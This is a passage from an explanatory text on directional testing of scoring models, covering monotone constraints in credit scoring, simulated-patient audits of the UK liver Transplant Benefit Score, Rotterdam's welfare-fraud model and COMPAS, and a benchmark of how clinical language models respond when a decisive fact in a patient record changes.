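Koklev measured how much accuracy models lose with constraints on five public datasets: American peer-to-peer loans from Lending Club, borrowers from a competition called Give Me Some Credit, Taiwanese credit card accounts, Polish companies at risk of bankruptcy, and a small set of German loans. For each dataset, Koklev used XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost to train one model with constraints and one without. Both models in a pair had the same training and test cases, the same features and the same grid of settings, with 625 combinations for most datasets and 256 for Lending Club. Any difference between them should therefore come from the constraints.

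Koklev chose the directions from economic reasoning and earlier credit research, checked them against the training data, and made sure each feature's numerical codes ran in a meaningful order. Koklev left features unconstrained when the evidence was ambiguous. The measured loss in predictive performance is probably smaller than it would be for a lender whose directions come from law or policy, because the data check made Koklev unlikely to constrain a feature whose data contradicted the economic argument.

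A notebook by Hall (2017) sets the direction of every constraint by the sign of the feature's correlation with default. A constraint chosen this way can smooth the curve relating a feature to predicted risk, but it cannot correct a misleading overall pattern in the data. Applied to the pneumonia records, this method could have required the model to lower the predicted risk of death for patients with asthma.

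The main measure of lost performance is the percentage by which the AUC falls when the constraints are on. The AUC here measures how well a model ranks defaulters above borrowers who repaid. Koklev also used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for default, 0 otherwise), for which lower is better. Each range in the table covers the results from the three libraries, and a negative value means that the constrained model did better. The last column comes from a separate experiment with XGBoost, in which Koklev deliberately reversed the constraints.

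| Dataset | Training cases | Features constrained | AUC cost | Brier cost | AUC cost, reversed constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.0 to 0.1% | −0.2 to 0.1% | 9.7% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.1 to 0.2% | 0.1 to 0.5% | 21.2% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 0.8 to 1.2% | 0.3 to 0.8% | 5.6% |
| Polish companies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.0 to 2.9% | 12.7 to 13.0% | about 4% |
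| German loans | 700 | 4 of 20 | −0.5 to 1.1% | −0.7 to 1.9% | 2.5% |

On the two largest datasets, the constraints barely reduced performance. The Lending Club result is the most realistic because Koklev trained on loans issued from 2007 to 2015 and tested on loans from 2017 and 2018, and a lender would also have to use past loans to predict later ones. Koklev split the other four datasets at random.

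These percentages understate the loss, because even a model that ranks borrowers at random has an AUC of 0.5. If a constraint lowers an AUC of 0.70 by 1%, the loss is 0.007, which is 3.5% of the model's advantage over chance. For the Polish companies, much of the loss also doesn't show up in the AUC. Only 4.7% of them went bankrupt, and the constrained models did 13.6% to 16.4% worse on the area under the precision-recall curve, which focuses on how well a model identifies those few.

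Koklev suggests that constraints reduce AUC more when there are many of them relative to the number of cases. The German and Polish data have about the same ratio, 5.7 and 5.6 constraints per thousand training cases, yet constraints lowered AUC by an average of 0.3% for the German loans and 2.4% for the Polish companies. This is weak evidence against the explanation, since the German test set has only 300 loans and the uncertainty range for XGBoost alone runs from a gain of 1.0% to a loss of 3.2%. Another possibility is that some of the Polish financial ratios do not have a monotone relation to bankruptcy. The five datasets differ in size, subject and number of constraints, so comparing them cannot show which explanation is right.

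### Constraints with the wrong sign

On average, the constraints worsened XGBoost's AUC by 0.9% and its Brier score by 3.0%. Reversing them increased these losses to 8.6% and 11.0%. Koklev takes this as evidence that the original directions were right and that the constraints restricted what the models could learn.

If risk rises with late payments but a constraint only allows predicted risk to fall, the model's best available curve is usually flat. A reversed constraint therefore works much like deleting the feature, and the loss in performance depends on how well each dataset's other features can replace the lost information. In Give Me Some Credit, six of the ten features were constrained, including much of the payment history, so reversing the constraints left little to predict with. The Polish data have 64 financial ratios that probably overlap a great deal, which would explain why reversing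 41 constraints there reduced performance only 1.6 times as much as imposing them correctly.

Accuracy is therefore an unreliable way to detect a constraint set in the wrong direction. Koklev's experiment reversed a dataset's constraints together, but a developer is more likely to get just one wrong. If the feature with the wrong constraint has a close substitute, the model can use that instead, just as a hospital model could use inhaler prescriptions to get around a constraint on asthma. Accuracy would hardly change, but the score would no longer respond to the constrained feature as it should.

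Koklev recommends plotting the unconstrained model's response curves before imposing a constraint, to find features for which a single direction is implausible. In the Taiwanese data, the unconstrained curves for repayment status had dips where a longer delay lowered the predicted risk. The constraint removed these dips and reduced the AUC by about 1%. The analyst has to judge whether such a dip is noise or a real pattern, because the curve alone does not show which it is.

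### Which borrowers gain and lose

A small change in average accuracy can hide larger changes for individuals. Alonso-Robisco, Carbo and colleagues trained XGBoost on Lending Club data with and without constraints in *Constrained machine learning models for credit default prediction*, and compared each borrower's predicted probability of default. The constraints pulled the predictions towards the average, so high risks fell and low risks rose. Predicted risk fell more for people who defaulted than for people who repaid, which explains why the constrained model was less accurate.

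De Haro Rodríguez and Alonso, two members of the team, add in *Rethinking AI in Credit Decision-Making* that the borrowers whose low predicted risks rose were often younger people with higher incomes. They report that accuracy fell in the second decimal place. That may be a larger loss than Koklev found on loans from the same company, though the two studies may have used different features and constraints. Both versions of the model relied on largely the same variables, such as loan term, instalment size, income and the FICO score, a standard American credit score.

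Alonso-Robisco and colleagues conclude that the constraints would not, in principle, harm people's access to credit. Whether they do depends on where the lender sets the cut-off. In the missed-payments model, for example, isotonic regression lowered the 20 applicants with one missed payment from 9% to 8.25% and raised the 12 with two from 7% to 8.25%.

| The lender refuses above | Approved before the repair | Approved after the repair |
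|---|---|---|
| 8% | 72 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| 8.5% | 72 of 100 | 92 of 100 |

At a cut-off of 8%, the applicants with two missed payments lose their approval after the repair, and nobody gains one. At 8.5%, the repair only adds approvals. A lender that introduces constraints should therefore compare the accuracy of the two models, and also count the decisions that change at its own cut-off and check who is affected.

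### Features learned from payment histories

The models so far take single numbers, such as "missed payments in the past two years", that an analyst has calculated from a longer history. A constraint on the calculated number does not always hold for the history behind it. Suppose a lender uses the growth of a customer's balance over the past year and requires the predicted risk to rise with it. If the balance a year ago had been 1,000 higher, the growth would be smaller, so the model would predict a lower risk for a customer who had owed more, even though it satisfies the constraint.

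In two papers of October 2026, Tan requires the score to be monotone in every entry of the history. This excludes the growth of a balance and the time since the last missed payment, but allows averages, maximums and counts. Many lenders already feed such summaries into constrained boosted trees, so Tan argues that comparing constrained with unconstrained models, as Koklev does, measures the performance lost to a guarantee that these lenders already have. Tan instead compares two monotone systems, one with summaries an analyst fixed in advance and one that learns its summaries from the data.

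The learned version reads the history month by month and keeps two running quantities. If xₜ is the exposure in month t, such as the balance or the number of days a payment is late, they are

eₜ = α × eₜ₋₁ + g₁(xₜ)

mₜ = the larger of mₜ₋₁ and g₂(xₜ)

The first is a total in which older months count for less, at a rate set by α, a number between 0 and 1. The second is the value for the worst month so far. α and the functions g₁ and g₂ are learned in training, but both functions must be non-decreasing, and the final score must never fall when either quantity rises. Raising any month's exposure therefore cannot lower either quantity, so it cannot lower the score.

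If α = 0.5 and g₁ and g₂ leave their inputs unchanged, a borrower who paid 30 days late in the first of three months ends with e = 7.5 and m = 30. If the late payment was in the last month instead, e is 30 and m is still 30. The recent delay counts at least as much as the old one. With a fixed α, this holds for any two months with equal exposures, so the design also satisfies the weak version of pairwise monotonicity.

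Tan tested whether the learned summaries improve predictions on large datasets from American Express, Home Credit and the American mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. They added nothing when the final model could use a large set of unconstrained features. They helped most when it could use only a few auditable summaries, but even then they recovered only about 5% of the accuracy lost to this restriction. The gain may be small because, in tests on simulated histories, a learned summary could reproduce many of the standard hand-made ones almost perfectly but did worse on others, such as the longest run of months over a limit.

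Tan also trained models on mortgages from boom years and tested them on mortgages from the financial crisis, when the default rate was about seven times as high. The learned summaries alone improved predictions with some random seeds and worsened them with others. Adding two public economic series as ordinary features made the predictions worse. Using the same two series to adjust how fast the memory fades and how heavily it weighs each event raised the AUC on Freddie Mac loans by 0.006 to 0.013 with all five seeds. Every version of the learned summaries was monotone in the payment history, so the guarantee about directions could not be used to predict which versions would help in a crisis.

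### When the expected direction is wrong

A direction constraint can force a model to misrepresent a relation that changes direction. Koklev gives age as an example, since its relation to default is often U-shaped, and advises leaving such features unconstrained. The loan model in Wang and colleagues' study raised a similar problem, because people with no debt may be riskier than people with a little. If so, a model constrained to predict more risk as debt rises will underestimate the risk for people without debt and overestimate it for people with a little, who will then be charged higher interest or refused loans.

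Tan answers that the constraint is a commitment about how a lender should treat people, not a hypothesis about the data, so a model that breaks it is unacceptable however well it predicts. This is persuasive for missed payments, since few people would accept a score that rises when a borrower misses one, even if the records supported it. It is much less persuasive for age or very low levels of debt, where no borrower is entitled to a score that moves in a particular direction. Lenders would do well to record which of their constraints rest on a principle and which on a belief about borrowers, because only those based on beliefs should be revised in light of contrary evidence.

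A monotone score can also be badly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities don't match actual default rates. For example, halving every prediction leaves a monotone model monotone, but it then predicts half as many defaults. In Koklev's benchmark, the effect of constraints on the Brier score ranged from a gain of 0.7% to a loss of 13.0%, and the change in AUC did not reliably predict it. The Brier score depends on both calibration and how well a model separates borrowers, so the Polish result does not prove that the probabilities became less reliable. Poor calibration is easy to repair without breaking the constraint, because any correction that preserves the order of the scores also preserves monotonicity. But the lender needs recent outcomes to fit such a correction, and it does not have them at the start of a crisis.

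Unfairness is harder to repair because a monotonicity check cannot detect when a model treats one group worse than another through features that all affect the score in the right direction. For example, a lender's score may improve with time at an address for every applicant, yet the lender may still refuse more members of a group whose work requires them to move often.

American law on such effects changed in 2026. A rule in force since 21 July removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Under that test, a policy that fell more heavily on a protected group could count as discrimination even if the lender had not intended it. KPMG (2026) notes that the Fair Housing Act and state laws on unintended effects remain unchanged, so mortgage lenders in particular still have reason to test for them. Greenberg Traurig's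 *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* adds that courts may not accept the CFPB's reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

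## Simulated people put through public scoring systems

Public bodies often score people using formulas that those people rarely see. Outsiders have tested some of these systems with simulated people. They write a record for someone who does not exist, change one fact, and compare the two scores. The best-documented case is the formula that ranks British patients for donated livers. Outsiders have also audited a Dutch welfare-fraud model, using the model file, and COMPAS, an American score for the risk of reoffending, using only a list of past scores.

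### How the Transplant Benefit Score works

Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, report that until 2018 livers went to transplant centres by geographic zone, and each centre chose among its own patients by estimated need. In March 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, introduced the National Liver Offering Scheme, which ranks adults across the country for each liver.

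The planners considered three goals for the ranking, according to the British Liver Trust, a patient charity. A scheme based on need offers the liver to the patient who would die soonest without it, and one based on utility offers it to the patient who would live longest with it. A scheme based on benefit offers it to the patient whose survival with the transplant would most exceed their survival without it. A working group recommended benefit in November 2014.

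The resulting Transplant Benefit Score (TBS) is a subtraction, which NHS Blood and Transplant defines as

TBS = M2 − M1

M2 is the number of days the patient is predicted to be alive in the five years after receiving this particular liver, and M1 is the same prediction for five years on the waiting list without a transplant. Each model gives a curve showing the patient's chance of being alive on each day, and the area under the curve up to five years is the expected number of days alive. The score is M2 minus M1, which is the area between the two curves. Someone with a predicted 1,550 days after a transplant and 400 days without one scores 1,150. The score can't exceed 1,826, the number of days in five years.

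The original version used 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the current version uses 16 about the patient and six about the donor. The patient's age and several blood tests count for every patient. Four facts, including the size and number of tumours, count only for patients with hepatocellular carcinoma, the main type of liver cancer.

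The score ranks patients only for livers donated after brain-stem death. Livers from donors whose hearts had stopped go to transplant centres, which choose the recipients themselves. The scheme also reserves about a tenth of the livers that reach its main adult list for patients with less common conditions, and ranks those patients by waiting time instead of by score.

### Adding cancer to a simulated patient

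In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (2023), Attia, Rowe and colleagues calculated scores for simulated patients with chronic liver disease, then gave the same patients cancer and recalculated the scores. This is a directional test, and the expected direction is hard to dispute because a tumour should not lengthen the time a patient would survive without a transplant.

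In the model, tumours usually raised predicted survival without a transplant. The median patient's predicted survival was multiplied by 2.08 for small tumours, 2.07 for multiple tumours and 1.49 for large ones, but the effect varied a great deal between patients. The middle half of the results ran from 1.38 to 5.05 for small tumours and from 1.00 to 3.78 for large ones, so predicted survival stayed the same or fell for about a quarter of patients with large tumours.

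The formula subtracts predicted survival without a transplant, so a longer prediction lowers the score. If the patient in the example above developed a second life-threatening disease, a small tumour, and that prediction rose from 400 days to 832, the score would fall from 1,150 to 718 and the patient would drop down the list. This assumes that predicted survival after a transplant stayed the same.

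National records were consistent with this result. In the scheme's first three years, excluding its suspension during the pandemic, patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score. They were 1.58 times as likely as patients with chronic liver disease alone to leave the list because they died or deteriorated.

Those records alone could not have established the fault. *Survival benefit of liver transplantation for patients with/without HCC* (2023) reports that patients with liver cancer die sooner on the waiting list than similar patients without it, which supports the expected direction. But it also reports that patients with cancer more often have better liver function, and that most patients without cancer gain more from a transplant. Cancer patients could therefore be offered fewer livers on average even if the benefit score were sound. The simulation distinguishes a faulty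 score from a sound one because it adds the tumour without changing the blood tests. The simulated patients are also believable, since liver cancer typically develops in people who already have chronic liver disease.

### Why the coefficients did not show it

The models behind the score are regressions with coefficients that anyone can read, which is supposed to make such faults easy to spot. In the 1990s pneumonia model, for example, the asthma fault showed up as one weight with the wrong sign. The liver models have no weight for cancer, so readers have no sign to check.

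NHS Blood and Transplant had fitted separate models to patients with and without cancer. For survival without a transplant, it used 3,859 registrations of patients without cancer, from 2006 to 2012, and 660 of patients with cancer, from 2009 to 2012. Adding cancer to a simulated patient's record therefore switches the patient to an equation with a different baseline and different coefficients. The effect of cancer is the difference between the two equations' predictions, which depends on everything else in the patient's record.

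A simplified example with invented numbers shows how each equation can look right by itself. Let severity be a measure of how badly the liver is working, and suppose predicted days without a transplant are

without cancer: 1,500 − 40 × severity

with cancer: 1,200 − 10 × severity − 20 × tumour size in centimetres

Every coefficient has the sign a doctor would expect. Survival falls as the liver gets worse and as the tumour grows. The intercept of the cancer equation is also 300 days lower.

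| Severity | Days without cancer | Days with a 3 cm tumour | Effect of adding the tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,300 | 1,090 | 210 days fewer |
| 12 | 1,020 | 1,020 | none |
| 25 | 500 | 890 | 390 days more |

The fault appears only in patients with severe liver disease. It comes from the second equation's shallow slope, which could easily arise if few cancer patients in the records had severe liver disease. Monotonicity checks within either group would miss it, because both equations are monotone in every feature. To find it, a tester has to score the same person with both equations and compare the results.

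In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues give this as a likely reason the problem lasted so long. They suspect that the cancer patients in the records were younger or healthier in other ways. That might explain the pattern, but they point out that it does not justify raising a particular patient's predicted survival when that patient gets cancer.

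### The 2022 revision

NHS Blood and Transplant replaced the coefficients and baseline survival curves on 4 October 2022, five months before Attia and colleagues' letter appeared. Patient groups credit the scheme's own monitoring for the revision, and work on it had begun years earlier. Taylor (2020), a statistician at the organisation, reported that the original models included factors chosen for clinical relevance, whether or not they were statistically significant. The organisation planned to refit the models on records running to 2016, four more years than before.

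In May 2023, after discussion in the monitoring committee, the organisation also manually set the effect of being a hospital inpatient to zero in the models for patients without cancer, although the effect had been statistically significant.

It is less clear how well the revision worked. In April 2025, seven patient organisations were still asking whether it had worked as intended, in a joint response to a formal review of the scheme (PSC Support, *NLOS Review*, 2025). The revised score still used separate models, so new coefficients could bring the old fault back in some patients. The easiest safeguard would be to run a fixed set of simulated patients through both models after every update and publish the results.

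Such a check could also catch software errors. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* records that an "unexpected and untested change" entered the liver scheme in September 2019, when the organisation updated its kidney and pancreas schemes. For eight days, the change affected how many patients appeared in the ranking for a liver.

### Younger patients and the five-year limit

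Age also moved the score in a surprising way. In November 2023 the *Financial Times* reported on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient with cystic fibrosis who had found out by accident that the score existed. Narayanan and colleagues recount that health service staff repeatedly told her she would not understand it. She then came across a web calculator built by Ewen Harrison, who co-wrote the cancer letter, and his team. By entering patients' details, she could see how heavily the score favoured older people.

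In 2024 researchers tested this on a larger scale, using the records of 2,093 people with chronic liver disease whom the transplant unit in Edinburgh had assessed between 2002 and 2023. They added representative synthetic data and calculated the scores. They excluded people with incomplete records or disease too mild for the waiting list, which left 1,808. The UKELD score, which measures the severity of liver disease from blood tests, had the same median in older and younger patients, and so did two measures used abroad.

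| Median | Aged 60 and over | Aged 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Severity (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted days alive without a transplant | 263 | 861 |
| Predicted days alive after a transplant | 1,599 | 1,573 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 1,317 | 706 |

Older patients scored nearly twice as high, almost entirely because of the second row. The two groups' predictions without a transplant differ by 598 days, while their predictions after one differ by only 26.

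The five-year limit explains why the predictions after a transplant are so close. About 85% of patients survive five years after the operation, so most people's predictions are near the five-year maximum. The predictions don't count any years lived after that. Suppose a 30-year-old would live another 30 years with a transplant and 2.4 years without one, while a 65-year-old would live 12 years with it and 0.7 without. The younger patient gains 27.6 years and the older one 11.3. With the five-year limit, the gains are at most 2.6 and 4.3 years, so the older patient gains more.

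The limit also prevents younger patients from scoring as high as older ones. A patient predicted to live 861 days without a transplant cannot score above 965, well below the older group's median, even if the operation guaranteed survival for the full five years.

A patient group had raised this objection through official channels in 2015, three years before the scheme began. The developers chose five years because they had data for that period but not for a longer one. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the public can learn little from a list of inputs about whom a score will favour, because the choice of what to predict can matter more. They also conclude that the five-year limit makes the score mostly a measure of need, although its designers introduced the score to account for survival after the operation.

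In the Edinburgh data, a quarter of patients aged 25 to 49 scored above 1,095, close to the level that three-quarters of the older patients exceeded. Some accounts therefore overstate the age effect, including that of Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, who told the *Financial Times* that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. The researchers found that many younger patients needed a UKELD score above 60 before an offer became likely, while some older patients could reach that point with a score below 49, the minimum for joining the waiting list.

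This is a violation only if it goes against the expected direction, and there is no agreement on what that direction should be for age. If the purpose is to prevent deaths in the next few years, patients who would die sooner should come first, and age may be a fair guide to which patients those are. If the purpose is to add as many years of life as possible, being younger should usually raise a patient's priority. In *National Liver Offering Scheme*, NHS Blood and Transplant tells the public that it expects the scheme to increase the life-years gained from donated livers and to reduce deaths on the waiting list. The five-year limit serves the aim of reducing deaths much better than the aim of increasing life-years.

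The prediction of survival without a transplant may be wrong because, according to the 2024 study, waiting-list data can be biased. Before 2018, for instance, centres gave livers to the patients they judged most in need, so the records often do not show how long the sickest patients would have lived without a transplant.

### The case for the scheme

The scheme's defenders can cite patient outcomes. Allen and colleagues had simulated allocating livers by need, utility and benefit, using registrations the models had not seen. Monitoring of the first two years after the launch found significantly lower mortality on the waiting list than before, and significantly better survival from the day a patient joined it. Survival after transplants did not worsen, and death rates on the list became equal across ages.

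Later figures are more mixed. Among people who joined the list before the scheme, 10% to 11% died or became too ill for a transplant within a year, compared with 6% to 12% of those who joined after it began, depending on the year. Within two years, the share was 12% to 14% for those who joined before and 9% to 14% for those who joined after. One-year survival after a transplant did not change significantly.

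The early improvement is hard to credit to the score itself, because the country moved from regional to national sharing at the same time. That change would have helped very ill patients in badly served regions under almost any ranking. The pandemic then disrupted transplants for more than a year. Average outcomes also don't resolve the criticism about cancer, because a scheme can save lives overall while ranking some patients for a bad reason.

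*UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm* (Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues, 2023), written by surgeons and physicians in Leeds and London, replied to that charge. According to a reader's comment on Narayanan and colleagues' essay, the reply argued that young people with cancer tend to have more stable livers, and that they do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. Both points are reasons to rank some cancer patients lower. The first, though, describes a difference between cancer patients and others on the list, which the simulation had removed by holding the rest of the record fixed. The second concerns survival after the operation, which belongs in M2, while the fault was in M1.

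Another point in the comment is harder to answer. The old system also ranked patients by a statistical formula, any likely successor would too, and the measure that critics preferred has its own problems with cancer patients. There are too few livers, so allocating them requires some rule. A directional test can show that a rule responds wrongly to one fact, but not that another rule would save more people.

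### What the review decided

The formal review of the scheme began in 2024. In their joint response, the patient organisations accepted that fewer people had died waiting. They asked for the calculation to be peer reviewed, the weight given to age to be reconsidered, and quality of life to be taken into account. One patient, who had a transplant at 39, described spending more than three years on the list and being unable to work by the second year.

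The review committee's draft report of September 2025 agreed with much of the critics' case. According to PSC Support's *NLOS*, the draft recommended that a new scheme should not use age as an unadjusted variable. It proposed a score based on need, which would include clinical factors beyond UKELD and possibly quality of life. Cancer and the less common conditions would share a single system, with standard extra points for certain diagnoses. The draft also proposed a tool for calculating scores and a way for patients to appeal, and the committee wanted appeals introduced immediately. It acknowledged that some changes already agreed for the existing scheme had gone unimplemented for more than five years.

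By December 2025 the committee had finished its work. Manas (2025), the organisation's medical director for transplantation, announced in the *Medical Director Bulletin* that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the implementation. Rowe co-wrote the letter that reported the cancer fault. Meanwhile, the allocation policy that took effect on 3 October 2025 still ranks patients by the old score, which still includes age among its inputs.

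An official calculator would be useful for testing as well as for patients. The allocation policy lists the inputs to the score but not their weights, which patient organisations complained were unclear. Harrison's web calculator was enough to show how the formula behaved, because a tester only needs to enter a record and read the result. But counting the patients who missed a liver because of the fault would require the real waiting list, with the ranking recalculated for every liver on offer.

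### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

Rotterdam used a machine-learning model from 2017 to 2021 to choose which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine *WIRED* obtained the model file and published their findings in *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023). The model was an ensemble of 500 decision trees with 315 inputs, trained on 12,707 earlier investigations. It gave each of roughly 30,000 recipients a risk score, and the city investigated those with high scores.

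With the file, the reporters could test as many invented recipients as they wanted without relying on anybody's website. They changed one trait at a time, and the score rose when the person became a woman, a parent, younger, or less fluent in Dutch. Sex calls for an invariance test, since few people would defend investigating a woman but not an otherwise identical man. Language is a less direct case, but in practice it separates migrants from people born in the Netherlands.

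Some inputs could not have passed a directional test however the model was trained, because the city had reduced several fields of caseworkers' written comments about recipients to whether a comment existed. Praise for someone's efforts to find work and a complaint about their lack of effort therefore entered the model as the same number.

The file did not show whether the scores were accurate. If the city had investigated some groups more often or more thoroughly, it would have found more violations among them, and the model would have learned to score those groups as higher risk. Checking this would require investigating people picked at random. The single-trait edits also left related inputs unchanged, so the measured effect of becoming a parent, for example, may not match the difference in scores between real parents and other people.

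### Reconstructing COMPAS from its scores

Outsiders had no calculator or file for COMPAS, a commercial product used by American courts and prison services, whose owner keeps the formula secret. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores for thousands of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, along with their ages and criminal records, and reported in 2016 that the scores were biased against black defendants. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, used the same data to work out part of the formula.

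The researchers could not change a defendant's age and run the program again, so they looked at the lowest score at each age. The person with that score probably has little besides age that adds to it, so a curve through the lowest scores gives an estimate of how the formula treats age alone. If the lowest raw score were 1.0 at age 20, 0.2 at 30 and −0.2 at 50, the score would fall by 0.8 over the first ten years and by only 0.4 over the next twenty, so the relation could not be a straight line.

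Rudin and colleagues found a curve of this kind, although the company's documentation described the score as linear in age. Younger people scored higher, as expected, but the shape of the curve affected the argument about race. Black defendants in the data were younger on average. Fitting a straight line to a curve that is steep at young ages underestimates the effect of being young, and some of the missed effect will look like an effect of race. After subtracting their estimated age curve, they found that the scores did not necessarily depend on race after accounting for criminal history. This did not show that the scores were fair, and their wording allows for a dependence on race that their method would miss.

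More troubling, many defendants with long criminal records had low COMPAS scores, the opposite of what a judge would expect. Rudin and colleagues could not tell from the outputs alone whether the formula gave too little weight to past crimes or somebody had entered wrong answers, though they thought data errors a likely cause. COMPAS uses a questionnaire of up to 137 items, most of which were missing from their data. A defendant has little chance of noticing an error when the calculation is secret. A tester with the program could add ten arrests to a simulated defendant's record and see whether the score rose.

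## Clinical language models when a decisive fact changes

A tester can run a directional test on a language model by rewriting one decisive fact in a patient's record. This test is harder than one that changes a number in a table of features, because the same fact may appear in several places in the record and the output is usually several paragraphs of advice instead of a score.

### The Causal Sensitivity Score

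In May 2026 Turk introduced the Causal Sensitivity Score, which uses 224 cases from tumour boards, meetings where surgeons, oncologists and other specialists agree on a cancer patient's treatment. Turk wrote a catalogue of edits to the cases, with a rule for how each should change a model's recommendations, and registered both before seeing any outputs. Each edit reverses or deletes a biomarker result, adds the failure of an earlier treatment, or changes the patient's surgical history or cancer stage.

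One edit turns a HER2-positive cancer into a HER2-negative one. HER2 is a protein that some tumours, especially breast tumours, produce in excess. Drugs such as trastuzumab attack tumours with this excess and generally do little for patients without it. The test runs as follows:

1. The model reads the original record and recommends treatment. For a HER2-positive tumour, this would normally include a drug that targets HER2.
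2. A program finds the HER2 result in the text and changes it to negative.
3. The model reads the edited record and makes new recommendations.
4. Another language model, acting as judge, applies the rule. The tested model scores 1 if it drops the HER2-targeted drug, 0 if it still recommends it, and 0.5 if it goes only part of the way.

The final score is the average over all edits. A model that gives the same advice whatever the record says scores 0.

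The catalogue produced 862 case-edit pairs. The program failed to change the text in 73 of them, which left 789 for each model. Turk tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, all since superseded. GPT-5.4 judged the other five models and Claude Opus judged GPT-5.4, so Turk also had Opus judge all six. The last two columns of the table come from a separate experiment on 100 surgery edits.

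| Model | All edits | All edits, Opus as only judge | Surgery edits, record supplied | Surgery edits, model looks up the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 0.473 | 0.428 | 0.170 | 0.230 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.439 | 0.391 | 0.135 | 0.160 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.432 | 0.372 | 0.115 | 0.235 |
| GPT-5 | 0.427 | 0.359 | 0.065 | 0.235 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.394 | 0.341 | 0.070 | 0.273 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.309 | 0.314 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

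No model earned half the available points. When a single judge scored every model, the ranking stayed the same, but the gap between GPT-5.4 and the model ahead of it shrank from 0.085 to 0.027, so much of GPT-5.4's apparent deficit came from having a different judge. Surgery edits produced the worst results, with no model scoring above 17.2%.

### Agreement with experts and response to change

Turk also scored each model's answer to the original case by how much of the tumour board's advice it contained, giving some recommendations more weight than others. No model ranked the same on this measure as on response to edits. Grok 4.20 covered the least of the board's advice but responded best to edits, while GPT-5.4 was in the upper middle on coverage and last on response to edits.

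The correlation between the two rankings is only −0.49, which is weaker than Turk's description of them as "nearly opposite" suggests. With six models, unrelated rankings would produce a correlation at least this far from zero about 36% of the time (p = 0.36). The correlation would have to be beyond about ±0.89 to pass the usual 5% threshold with so few models. The results therefore give little reason to believe that models which agree more with experts respond less to new facts. However, GPT-5.4's results alone are enough to show that a high coverage score doesn't guarantee responsiveness.

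A model can easily do well on one measure and poorly on the other. Suppose a model recommends chemotherapy and trastuzumab for every breast cancer. Its recommendation for a HER2-positive patient might match the board's advice completely, and the coverage score would not show that the model had ignored the HER2 result.

### Looking up the record without using it

A model might miss a change because it overlooks one line in a long record. Turk tested this by running the models as agents that requested sections of the patient's chart one at a time. Each model made seven or eight requests per case on average, and all six requested the procedures section, which contains the surgical history, at similar rates.

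Five models scored higher this way, by 2.5 to 20.3 percentage points. GPT-5.4 retrieved much the same information but still scored 0.050, so failure to find the information cannot explain its result. It scored 0 on 90 of the 100 edits, compared with 93 when it received the whole record at once, and its fully correct updates fell from three to none. Even Claude Sonnet 4.6, which improved most, scored 0 on 60 edits.

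The experiment does not show why the other five improved, because working as an agent changes both the structure of the prompt and how the model gets its information. Turk proposes separating the two effects by giving each model the same retrieved passages in a single prompt.

### Edits that contradict the rest of the record

GPT-5.4's unchanged advice may have been reasonable. Three medical annotators reviewed a sample of 100 edits and judged 37 incoherent, including 29 of the 49 surgery edits. A surgery edit counted as incoherent if even one annotator objected to it. Surgeons would not normally operate to cure a patient whose cancer had already spread, but some of these edits added such an operation to the record. A model that kept its advice scored 0, whether it had treated the record as unreliable or failed to register the operation.

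An edit can also be incomplete. If a program deletes the entry for an operation but the doctors' notes still call the patient "post-op", the record becomes inconsistent. The HER2 edit could have the same problem if the medication list still included trastuzumab. Unlike a table of features, where a single field holds the fact, a written record may still contain most of the evidence for the original fact after one sentence is changed, so a fair test has to update every passage that depends on it.

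Real records also contain contradictions, and detecting them is useful. *Towards Error-Free EHRs* (2026) presents a benchmark for checking whether clinical notes agree with the tables in the same patient's record. A model that does well on that task might do badly on Turk's surgery edits because it detects the conflict. Turk plans to stop the program from inserting such operations into records of metastatic cancer, and to give half a point to models that point out the contradiction. Reporting such answers separately would be clearer, because half a point would make them look like partial updates.

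However, incoherence does not seem to explain the low surgery scores. When Turk counted only the coherent surgery edits, the scores of five of the six models stayed the same or fell. The average across all six models was about 0.10 on both the full set of 49 surgery edits and the 20 coherent ones. If the models had scored low mainly because they discounted impossible records, they should have scored higher on the coherent edits. But each model had only one to five coherent edits, too few to tell much about any particular model. Outside the surgery group, annotators objected to only eight of 51 edits, which makes the low overall scores more credible than the surgery scores.

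The expected directions are another weak point, because Turk wrote all the rules and no oncologist had independently checked them. Even the HER2 rule has exceptions, since doctors use one HER2-targeted drug, trastuzumab deruxtecan, for some breast cancers that count as HER2-negative but still carry a little of the protein. The automated judge and the majority of the annotators gave the same score in 69 of the 100 sampled cases, and most disagreements were about whether an answer deserved half a point.

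Expert panels can supply the expected answers instead. *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* (McCoy and colleagues, 2025) uses script concordance testing, an established method in medical education. Each of its 750 questions describes a patient, adds a piece of information, and asks how that information affects the likelihood of a diagnosis or the case for a treatment. An answer's score depends on how well it agrees with the panel. GPT-4o, the best of four models that are now obsolete, scored 63.6%. The models often matched medical students but scored below senior residents and attending physicians.

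### Swapping the evidence for a diagnosis

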